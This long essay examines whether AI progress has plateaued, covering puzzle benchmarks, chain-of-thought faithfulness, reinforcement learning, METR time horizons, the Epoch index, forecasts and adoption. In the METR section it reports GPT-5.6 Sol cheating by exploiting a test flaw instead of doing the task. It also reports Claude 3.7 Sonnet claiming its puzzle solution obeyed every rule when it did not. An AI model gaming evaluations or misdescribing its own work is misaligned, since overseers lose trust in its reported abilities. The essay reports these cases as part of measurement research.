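Claude Opus wrote most of Lawsen's comment, and Marcus reports in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that it began as a joke and contained mathematical errors. But the comment was right about River Crossing. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so Apple had marked models wrong for not solving impossible cases. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases but pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 moves.

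### The same puzzles with other models and methods

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling with four disks or more and often moving disks back and forth legally without getting closer to the goal.

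River Crossing gave the opposite result when the test included only solvable puzzles. Gemini reliably solved cases with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, a much smaller puzzle with very few valid solutions. So the number of moves is a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is for a model.

Splitting up the work has made far longer solutions possible. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) reports a system that completed a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes more than a million moves. The system used separate LLM calls for each small step and chose among several answers by vote.

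Voting works when mistakes are rare. If a model gets a step right 92% of the time, the majority answer from three independent attempts will be right 98% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time and its wrong answers agree, the majority answer will be right 35% of the time.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found both situations when they gave the models the solution strategy. On Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% on any step. On larger versions of Checkers Jumping, it got most steps right but failed more than half the time on a few hard ones, so voting could not correct those errors.

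They addressed this by having the model predict several moves ahead and combining predictions made from neighbouring positions. o4-mini could then solve puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour, compared with 11 when it handled each move in isolation. The hard steps also differed between models, which suggests weaknesses in particular models more than a barrier they all share.

Later models still fail on some large puzzles. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 21 types of puzzle and gives detailed results for ten. In nine of those ten, GPT-5 solved none of the five hardest examples. It also sometimes wrote less on harder puzzles, as the models Apple tested had. On the Galaxies puzzle, its average output fell from about 17,800 tokens at the normal level to 5,400 at the hard level.

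The most recent comparison is in *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026). In April, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of the 200 puzzles in each of three sets: very hard sudokus, a sudoku variant called Snowflake, and mazes. In October, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved nearly all of 50 hard Snowflake puzzles, usually in under a minute. The two tests used different Snowflake puzzles, so this is only a rough measure of progress.

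The sudokus remained much harder. Opus 5.5 reached its output limit on 14 of 50, while Astra and Sol ended in technical errors on 6 and 11 respectively. So running out of room does explain some failures in October 2026, although that objection did not explain Apple's results.

In *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, Lawrence Chan of the AI testing organisation METR warned against drawing broad conclusions from Apple's results. According to The Decoder, he places both human and machine reasoning somewhere between the extremes of real thinking and rote memorisation. The later puzzle results fit this view, since the same model could solve a river-crossing puzzle with 100 pairs but fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks.

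### Does the chain of thought produce the answer?

Kambhampati's group challenges the usual view that a chain of thought records how the model reached its answer. Whether the text is an accurate account of that process is a separate question from whether writing it improves the answer.

There is good reason to doubt its accuracy. One reason is the group's experiment with wrong and irrelevant chains of thought, and Apple's transcripts provide others. In a River Crossing puzzle with two pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged three legal positions as illegal, missed an illegal one, and then described its solution as obeying every rule. On a two-disk Tower of Hanoi, it found the correct three moves almost at once and then repeated them six times before answering.

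Kambhampati and colleagues object even to calling this text "thinking", because the word encourages people to believe the text shows how the model works. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), from the same group, warns against relying on the text to monitor AI systems where safety is critical.

However, the group accepts that writing the text helps, as it did in the addition test by Sinha and colleagues. The text may act as working memory. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro's chains of thought grew in proportion to the complexity of the plan, which supports this explanation.

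That evidence isn't decisive. The study relied on summaries of what Gemini wrote, the kind of evidence Kambhampati's group distrusts, and *Beyond Semantics* cautions against reading much into the link between length and difficulty.

Still, the content of the text must matter in some tasks, because wrong totals in the record made ordinary LLMs less accurate in the addition test. A chain of thought can therefore contain both results that the model uses and explanations that do not describe how the model works.

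### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

The third challenge is that reinforcement learning only makes a model better at finding answers it could already reach. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it within *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

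Suppose a base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of ten problems. After training, it has a 90% chance on each of six and no chance on the other four.

| Attempts per problem (*k*) | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful when it gets only one attempt, but the base model can solve a wider range of problems. Yue and colleagues found that current RLVR produced no fundamentally new patterns of reasoning and that the trained models stayed within the limits of their base models. They suggest the training may explore too few kinds of solution, or may need many rounds of interaction with an environment.

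*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) later found the same pattern in a small experiment. It examined 29 school-level maths problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved 23.5% of them on a single random attempt, and all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the benefit of short training came from better answer formatting, although longer training also modestly improved reasoning. The model was very small and the problems were easy, so the result may not apply to the largest systems.

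Apple's own data complicates the claim. With equal computation, Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning and non-reasoning models had similar pass@*k* on MATH-500, an older set of maths problems, but the reasoning models did better on newer competition problems and medium-sized puzzles. The researchers could not tell whether the advantage on the competition problems came from better reasoning on harder problems or from less leakage of the newer problems into the training data.

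A high pass@*k* can also reflect luck. Every answer on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would have a 63% chance of including the right one.

Even if reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at steps it can already do, the effect can amount to a new ability on long problems. Suppose a solution has 30 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. The base model could solve the problem in principle, but it would need hundreds of millions of attempts to have an even chance of one complete success. If training raised its accuracy to 95% per step, it would succeed on about 21% of attempts.

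A model that never solves the 30-step problem receives no reward for it, so training is hard to start. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this is why standard RLVR stays within the base model's limits, and that training with a curriculum, a planned progression of problems, can extend those limits. A model could practise the short parts first and later learn to combine them.

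The dispute therefore suggests that ordinary RLVR may run out of problems that a given base model can learn from. That would not by itself imply a general plateau, because developers can improve the base model or change the kind of problems and their order.

### Hard puzzles and research mathematics

In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The best score by a leading AI model rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a score of 90.4% for Claude Opus 5.

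The same article reports that during tests on the newer ARC-AGI-3 games, Opus 5 translated tasks into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, which researchers had not seen a model do before. This looks more like working out a rule than recalling a stored answer, though the model's notes are open to the same doubts as any other chain of thought. As with ARC-AGI-3, part of the rise in scores may have come from training on similar puzzles.

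AI scores in mathematics have risen similarly. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on Tier 4, the hardest level of the FrontierMath test, was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the one problem in the tier that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, declared the tier saturated.

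The two scores come from different sets of problems. The original tier had 50 problems, and the corrected version of June 2026 has 43. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If Tier 4 had flawed answers at that rate, a perfect model would still have scored about 58% on the original set, so the corrections cannot account for most of the rise from 5%.

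These problems have known answers, so a computer can mark them. FrontierMath Erdős instead consists of 68 problems that nobody had solved when the test began. AI solved two of them within the fixed budget. That is a much lower rate than on Tier 4, but even one correct solution is a new result.

Willison (2026) quotes someone who had spent several weeks on an open problem, then learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved it, and expected to have to revise their opinions about generative AI. Individual examples like this one show that a model can solve a new problem, but not how often it fails.

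On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They came from the unreleased model behind its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that they include results on the Riemann zeta function and a case of the Hodge conjecture, both connected with famous unsolved problems.

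Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Other mathematicians had only a day to examine the collection by 7 October, so computer checking was the main evidence that any of it was correct. After a proof passes, people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claimed theorem and judge whether the result is new and important.

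Readers also cannot calculate a success rate from the 722 manuscripts unless OpenAI discloses how many problems the model attempted. The two successes out of 68 are more informative in that respect.

OpenAI's release came after the winter of 2025, the deadline Wyeth had accepted for changing his mind, but one correct and original result from the collection would meet the rest of his test. These results are strong evidence against the claim that reasoning models can only repeat solutions they have seen.

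### Beyond maths and code

Sceptics predicted that the gains would not spread far beyond problems with checkable answers. Researchers can test this on other kinds of questions by turning a model's reasoning on or off, or by varying its length.

Some of the gains carry over to factual questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compared models using reasoning with the same models using little or none. Reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy by 21.3% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and by 50.3% on FRAMES, where each answer requires combining several facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 9.8% on SimpleQA and 15.9% on FRAMES.

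When it used minimal reasoning, GPT-5 declined to answer 75% of the FRAMES questions, so part of its gain probably came from answering more often. Turning reasoning on helped, but making it longer was not yet an effective way to improve factual answers.

The results were worse for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that more reasoning effort made no significant difference on the ToMBench and ToMATO benchmarks. On HiToM, which includes harder questions about what one person thinks another person believes, longer reasoning could lower accuracy.

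In a 2025 Salesforce study that Marcus cites, models succeeded at customer-management tasks only 35% of the time when the tasks took several turns of conversation.

These studies mostly involve older models than those that produced the mathematical results of autumn 2026, so the gap may have narrowed since. They also use questions whose answers can be marked, even if developers seldom train on such questions. They therefore cannot measure whether a model can choose a worthwhile research question or judge a new business idea, where experts may disagree for years about what counts as success.

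## Has overall progress slowed?

A model could get better at planning puzzles and mathematics while AI as a whole stalled, so testing the plateau thesis also requires broader measures. The two best known are the time horizon, which the testing organisation METR calculates from software tasks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Both rose faster after 2024 than before.

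### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a range of software tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. The shortest tasks take people a few seconds. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR researcher Rein gives the example of deciding which of a few files probably contains a password. GPT-2, released in 2019, could already do that.

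Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains how METR turns the results into one number. Each model attempts every task about eight times. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the time a person needs. One way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *b* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. For an 80% chance, (*t*/*h*)^*b* has to equal 0.25. If *b* is 1, the 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if *b* is 0.5, it is a sixteenth.

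A model with a 12-hour horizon may itself finish a 12-hour task in minutes.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
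| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*. In March, METR published an analysis of how its modelling choices affect the results and a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, including that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was originally estimated at 14.5 hours. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or five to six weeks of progress at recent rates, so the correction barely changes the trend.

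Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1* gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, and later estimates by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute are close to four months. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on computation. It did not predict a plateau, and soon after 2026 began, METR's figures became too imprecise to test its forecast.

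### Where the measurements run out

Many arguments rest on this one graph. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called it the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. But METR has few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range through which the leading models' horizons advanced in 2025.

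METR added longer tasks in January 2026, but models soon became too capable for those as well. METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a model succeeds at almost every task, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to half.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task, and METR's June 2026 estimates of its horizon depended heavily on how the researchers scored those attempts. The estimate was 11.3 hours if they counted the attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted them as successes. A third scoring method gave 71 hours or more. METR did not regard any of the three estimates as robust.

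The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for errors in these times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all the models alike shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The slope could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which the data could not rule out.

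The statistician William Fithian found a different problem in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). He reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This makes the rapid growth in time horizons in 2024 less impressive, because models were then moving through the easier range. It doesn't explain away the growth from 60 minutes to about 12 hours between February 2025 and February 2026.

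METR's next update came on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

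The models did less well on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is roughly what Ruthenis and Wyeth predicted for work that no program can check. But this is only one round of results, and it would point to a plateau in judgement only if later models did no better.

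### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI builds its index (ECI) from a large table of benchmark scores, estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. This does not require timing people, and it lets the researchers drop saturated tests, add harder ones, and still place old and new models on one scale.

GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. That implies an earlier rate of about eight points a year. Epoch's later analysis, with data to September 2026, puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The rate from GPT-5 to Astra was about 16 points a year.

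So progress on this measure sped up once and has been steady since. That counts against the plateau thesis, but it also doesn't support the view that the public record shows an explosion.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, a gain of fifteen points a year would mean a doubling every four months, which matches the recent estimates for METR's measure. The agreement is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both measures rely on tasks that are easy to score. A point on the index also has no fixed practical meaning, since a ten-point gain might transform programming but make no difference to nursing.

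### Models that the public has not seen

Developers have stronger models than the ones they sell, so public scores can lag behind the best existing models. METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic to examine this. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks this was mostly because Anthropic was using AI in its research.

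Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's other reservations: the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the acceleration look larger.

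Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), who finds the report alarming, concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading.

Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much". I would put less weight on the doubling than METR does for the same reason.

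But even without the doubling, there is a case against a plateau, because METR's low figure of 1.3 is still an acceleration. Its researchers also saw no sign of a shortage of data, computation or ideas that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though they said they were not confident.

### Three announcements of a wall

Commentators have declared a plateau at least three times since 2022. Each time they had noticed something real, but the best models kept improving.

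Marcus's "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", published in March 2022, argued for hybrid systems. He recalls in Fortune (2025) that people in the industry made fun of him. LeCun joked that cars with AI-powered driving assistance weren't hitting walls either, and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". GPT-3.5, released the same month as the article, had a time horizon of 36 seconds. A year later, GPT-4 had a time horizon of about five minutes on the same version of the test.

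The second announcement came in late 2024, after reports that larger models were disappointing their developers. Marcus dates the first public signs to remarks by the investor Marc Andreessen that November. The reports seem to have been right about larger models, but developers moved on to reasoning models, and the Epoch index shows no pause in progress.

GPT-5's release in August 2025 brought the third. *'It's almost tragic'* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Altman admitted OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch and talked about a bubble, and that critics felt events had vindicated Marcus. But METR's measurements show continued progress. GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes, more than three times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released six months earlier. Six months after GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours.

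People had expected a spectacular improvement because the model's name had a new whole number, and they judged the model against that expectation. One disappointing product is weak evidence about the trend, especially when competitors release a new model every few weeks.

Only the 2024 episode involved a method running into trouble, and it is the best precedent for the plateau thesis. It also shows how quickly developers can switch to another method when they have the money to try several at once.

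### The bet between Wyeth and Kokotajlo

Wyeth was sceptical enough to bet money on METR's time horizons with Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*. In 2025 he wrote that he increasingly suspected much of the recent progress was an illusion. He thought models were overfitting to benchmarks, some of which might have leaked into their training data. He also thought METR was competent enough to detect this before time horizons reached eight hours.

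They did not. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was 14.5 hours. Wyeth conceded, saying he had expected for a couple of months that he would lose but was still surprised by the score. Kokotajlo asked him to send the money to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty. Wyeth congratulated him and said they had both hoped Kokotajlo would be wrong.

By then Wyeth had changed his mind about several things. He had underestimated how far reasoning models could improve by writing out their steps. He had doubted that the techniques that worked for text prediction would also work for reinforcement learning, and he now thought that AI companies could reliably turn money into capability. He also suspected that optimism had distorted his reasoning, because he had hoped the obstacles would remain. After the bet he considered very short timelines more likely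 than not, though he still gave much longer ones substantial probability, and he said METR's figure was not the main reason for his view.

He kept some of his doubts. He thought he had been right that developers would struggle to make models reason in internal numbers instead of words. In late 2025 he still saw long sequences of decisions, such as playing through a Pokémon game, as the models' greatest weakness, and he found agents of little use outside programming. He had not seen a very convincing original insight from an LLM, and he accepted that his earlier, more sceptical view might yet prove right. That was before the mathematical results of autumn 2026, which bear directly on whether LLMs can produce original insights.

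### How the forecasts have done

| Who | Forecast | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus | AI will manage fewer than eight of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027 | Undecided |
| Ruthenis | GPT-5 will improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 did on GPT-4 | No fair test, because he meant a model with 100 times GPT-4's computation |
| Ruthenis | AI will probably beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | About nine months early |
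| Ruthenis | The breakthrough that leads to AGI will probably come in the 2030s | Undecided |
| Wyeth | The missing functions will probably take decades to find | Undecided, but he now thinks he was probably wrong |
| Wyeth | METR's horizons will expose illusory progress before eight hours | Wrong |
| *AI 2027* | By about now, AI will complete software tasks that take people months | Too fast |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" by early 2027 | Due within months |
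| Cotra | Forecasts of January 2026 for software engineering that year | Too slow |

Few of the sceptics' forecasts can be judged yet, because most have later deadlines or vague terms. The clearest one failed. Ruthenis, though a sceptic, overestimated how well AI would do on FrontierMath. He had warned that his other predictions might not hold if AI "solved" mathematics as a whole, and AI has come closer to that than he seems to have expected.

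People who expected fast progress have made mistakes in both directions. According to Naam, the original *AI 2027* forecast was that models would complete tasks that take people months by late 2026, and tasks that take more than a year by the end of 2027. He quotes Benjamin Todd's estimate, based on Anthropic's index, that the strongest models can complete tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours. A working month is about 160 hours, so the forecast was well ahead of actual progress, even on a generous reading of the benchmarks.

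*AI 2027* was too slow on another indicator. Mowshowitz notes that, if METR is right, the pace of AI research doubled several months earlier than in the scenario. Kokotajlo had come to expect the intelligence explosion later than in his scenario, but in November he told readers it would be happening in 2027 "after all".

Anthropic forecast that AI systems with roughly the intellectual ability of a Nobel Prize winner in most fields would exist by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6%. No public evidence suggests that such a system exists yet, though a few months remain.

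Cotra erred the other way. Weeks after making her forecasts on 14 January 2026, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the ones about software engineering were much too conservative. In its 2026 report on the future of AI research, the Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is also substantially underestimating progress.

Forecasters have tended to underestimate how well AI would do on tests and overestimate how well it would do unsupervised work, so anyone who extrapolates from the tests to the work should expect their forecasts to be too early. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that extrapolating Anthropic's acceleration implies superintelligence within a year, but calls that extrapolation naive.

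### What still favours the doubters

Reliability lags far behind peak performance. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at 63 minutes, a ratio of about 14. For GPT-4 the ratio was about six. If errors simply compounded at a constant rate, the ratio would be about three, so besides accumulating errors over long tasks, models also fail at some short ones.

The 80% horizon has still grown quickly. GPT-4's was 37 seconds, and Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's at four hours, which works out to a doubling about every four months. Models achieve reliable performance later than occasional success, but their reliability is still improving, at least on METR's tasks.

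Doubters have stronger evidence from real work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published data on how often AI agents complete tasks for their own researchers. Naam calculates that the agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's tasks are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI one.

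Part of that gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and someone who already knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would leave gaps of about four and three times. Those are still large, and they probably reflect unclear goals, unreliable tools and other complications that benchmark designers remove.

Naam thought OpenAI's earlier data, published in September, showed a flat trend. In November he described slow growth that was falling further behind the forecasts. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that success on longer tasks roughly doubled in seven months. Naam's descriptions and this result can both be true. The lower half of this table shows the results of fitting the type of curve METR uses to OpenAI's two success rates, assuming the tasks are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

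| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

These horizons are rough because each curve rests on only two points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. They suggest that agents became much better at long tasks but remained almost as likely to fail at short ones. By these estimates, the 50% horizon doubles about every five months, close to the benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon takes more than a year and a half to double. An employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised would care mostly about the 80% horizon.

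Agents' success depends as much on the kind of task as on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they came to trust them, in which case the success rates understate the improvement.

Learning from experience also remains weak. An LLM's network does not change while it works, so after a month on a job, a model is no better at it than on the first day, except for any notes it can reread. Developers have found ways around this. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, depended on software that managed its record of earlier events. Good notes may be enough for a short game, but nobody has shown that they can replace what a person learns in years on a job. The functions Wyeth considers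 missing include this kind of continual learning.

### What Marcus and LeCun claim now

LeCun's position has changed least. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him as saying that LLMs are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. This claim is about the method's eventual limit and gives no date for reaching it, so scores could rise for many more years without contradicting it.

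Marcus has shifted his emphasis from AI's capabilities to its finances. In 2025 he told Hoffmann, in *'Not on the Best Path'*, that LLMs had reached a "point of diminishing returns". In his post of 13 November 2026, *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), he argues that training is getting more expensive, competition has pushed prices down, and profits remain elusive. He points to falling share prices at Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power for AI. On television the same week he compared OpenAI to WeWork, the office-sharing company, according to Asianet Newsable's *Gary Marcus Warns OpenAI Could Become 'WeWork Of AI'*.

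In the post, Marcus discusses capability mainly in terms of unreliability. He says that the systems still follow instructions poorly and that companies have rehired people they had replaced. He acknowledges the argument that the systems are improving, but answers that they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. This is a weaker claim than saying that they have stopped improving.

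The financial argument dates from August 2023, when he first warned that generative AI might be a dud. He also predicted that companies using similar methods and data would lose their leads and fight price wars, and he can fairly claim some credit for that. He admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. His post suggested that Anthropic's stock market listing could be in jeopardy. A week later, Newsroom America repeated MIT Technology Review's description of the listing as a blockbuster.

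He also has a technical defence. In an interview that Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026) describes, he says that since late 2023 companies have surrounded their models with conventional programming, the hybrid he proposed in 2022, and that nobody wants to admit it. There is some evidence for this. When Anthropic accidentally published the code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, the code had more than 500,000 lines, none of them part of the model. One study estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the program carries out the actions the model outputs.

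But most of that code manages permissions, tools and memory, and encodes no knowledge of the problem the model is solving. Marcus originally argued that networks needed symbols to reason reliably, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote their long valid plans without tools.

If investors do lose faith, developers may have to train smaller models and train them less often, and progress could slow sharply. Marcus would then have been right about the business. Progress would have stalled, as in the plateau thesis, but because of a lack of money rather than the models' inability to plan.

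## Has AI use turned into more output or fewer jobs?

The bottleneck thesis predicts a gap between what AI can do and what it changes. This section looks for that gap by following AI from the people who have access to it to the firms that pay for it, the work it speeds up, and national output and employment. The evidence up to December 2026 is far better for software than for other industries, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record much of what they do.

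### A billion users, most of them light ones

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. Someone who asks for one recipe a week counts as much in these totals as a lawyer who works with it all day, so payment is a better sign of commitment. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), OpenAI told investors in November that about 100 million people paid for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users.

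Even paying users often didn't use the best models. In a 2025 conversation published by O'Reilly, Narayanan cited Altman's figure that fewer than 7% of paying users had used a reasoning model on any given day. The share who had ever tried one was probably higher. Use rose once GPT-5 began choosing the model for them. This delay is weak evidence for one lasting decades, because a new default setting can largely remove it.

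In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming compared how quickly people took up generative AI, the personal computer (PC) and the internet, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. Overall, generative AI spread faster than either the PC or the internet, but at work it spread only about as fast as the PC.

That is slower than it sounds, because a PC cost thousands of dollars in today's money and ChatGPT has a free version. If workplaces took up both at the same speed, price was probably not the main obstacle. Quick adoption can also come long before any benefit, as it did with the PC. Solow made his remark about the missing productivity gains in 1987, when PCs were already common in offices, and the boom that economists credit to computers began in the mid-1990s.

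### Firms that use AI and firms that profit from it

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. The share that reported using it in any business function, not only in producing goods and services, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok both discussed the figures in August 2026.

At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI in a little under five years. This is only a rough guide, because adoption rarely follows a straight line, but it suggests the first step will take years. The survey can't show how long the later steps will take, because a firm answers yes whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or the whole company has reorganised around AI. It also gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank.

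Large firms have gone further. The consulting firm McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%.

This is what we would expect if the bottleneck thesis were right, though the profit figure could stay flat for other reasons. Firms were asked only whether there was an effect, so a firm whose gain grew from 1% to 5% of profit would give the same answer in both years. Competition can also pass the benefit to customers. If every accounting firm used AI to halve the cost of preparing a tax return and then cut its price by the same amount, customers would gain while the firms' profits barely moved. Profit is therefore a poor measure of how much more a firm produces, and researchers have to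 look at the work itself.

### Do programmers finish tasks faster?

METR ran the best-known experiment on this question between February and June 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes METR's summary. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

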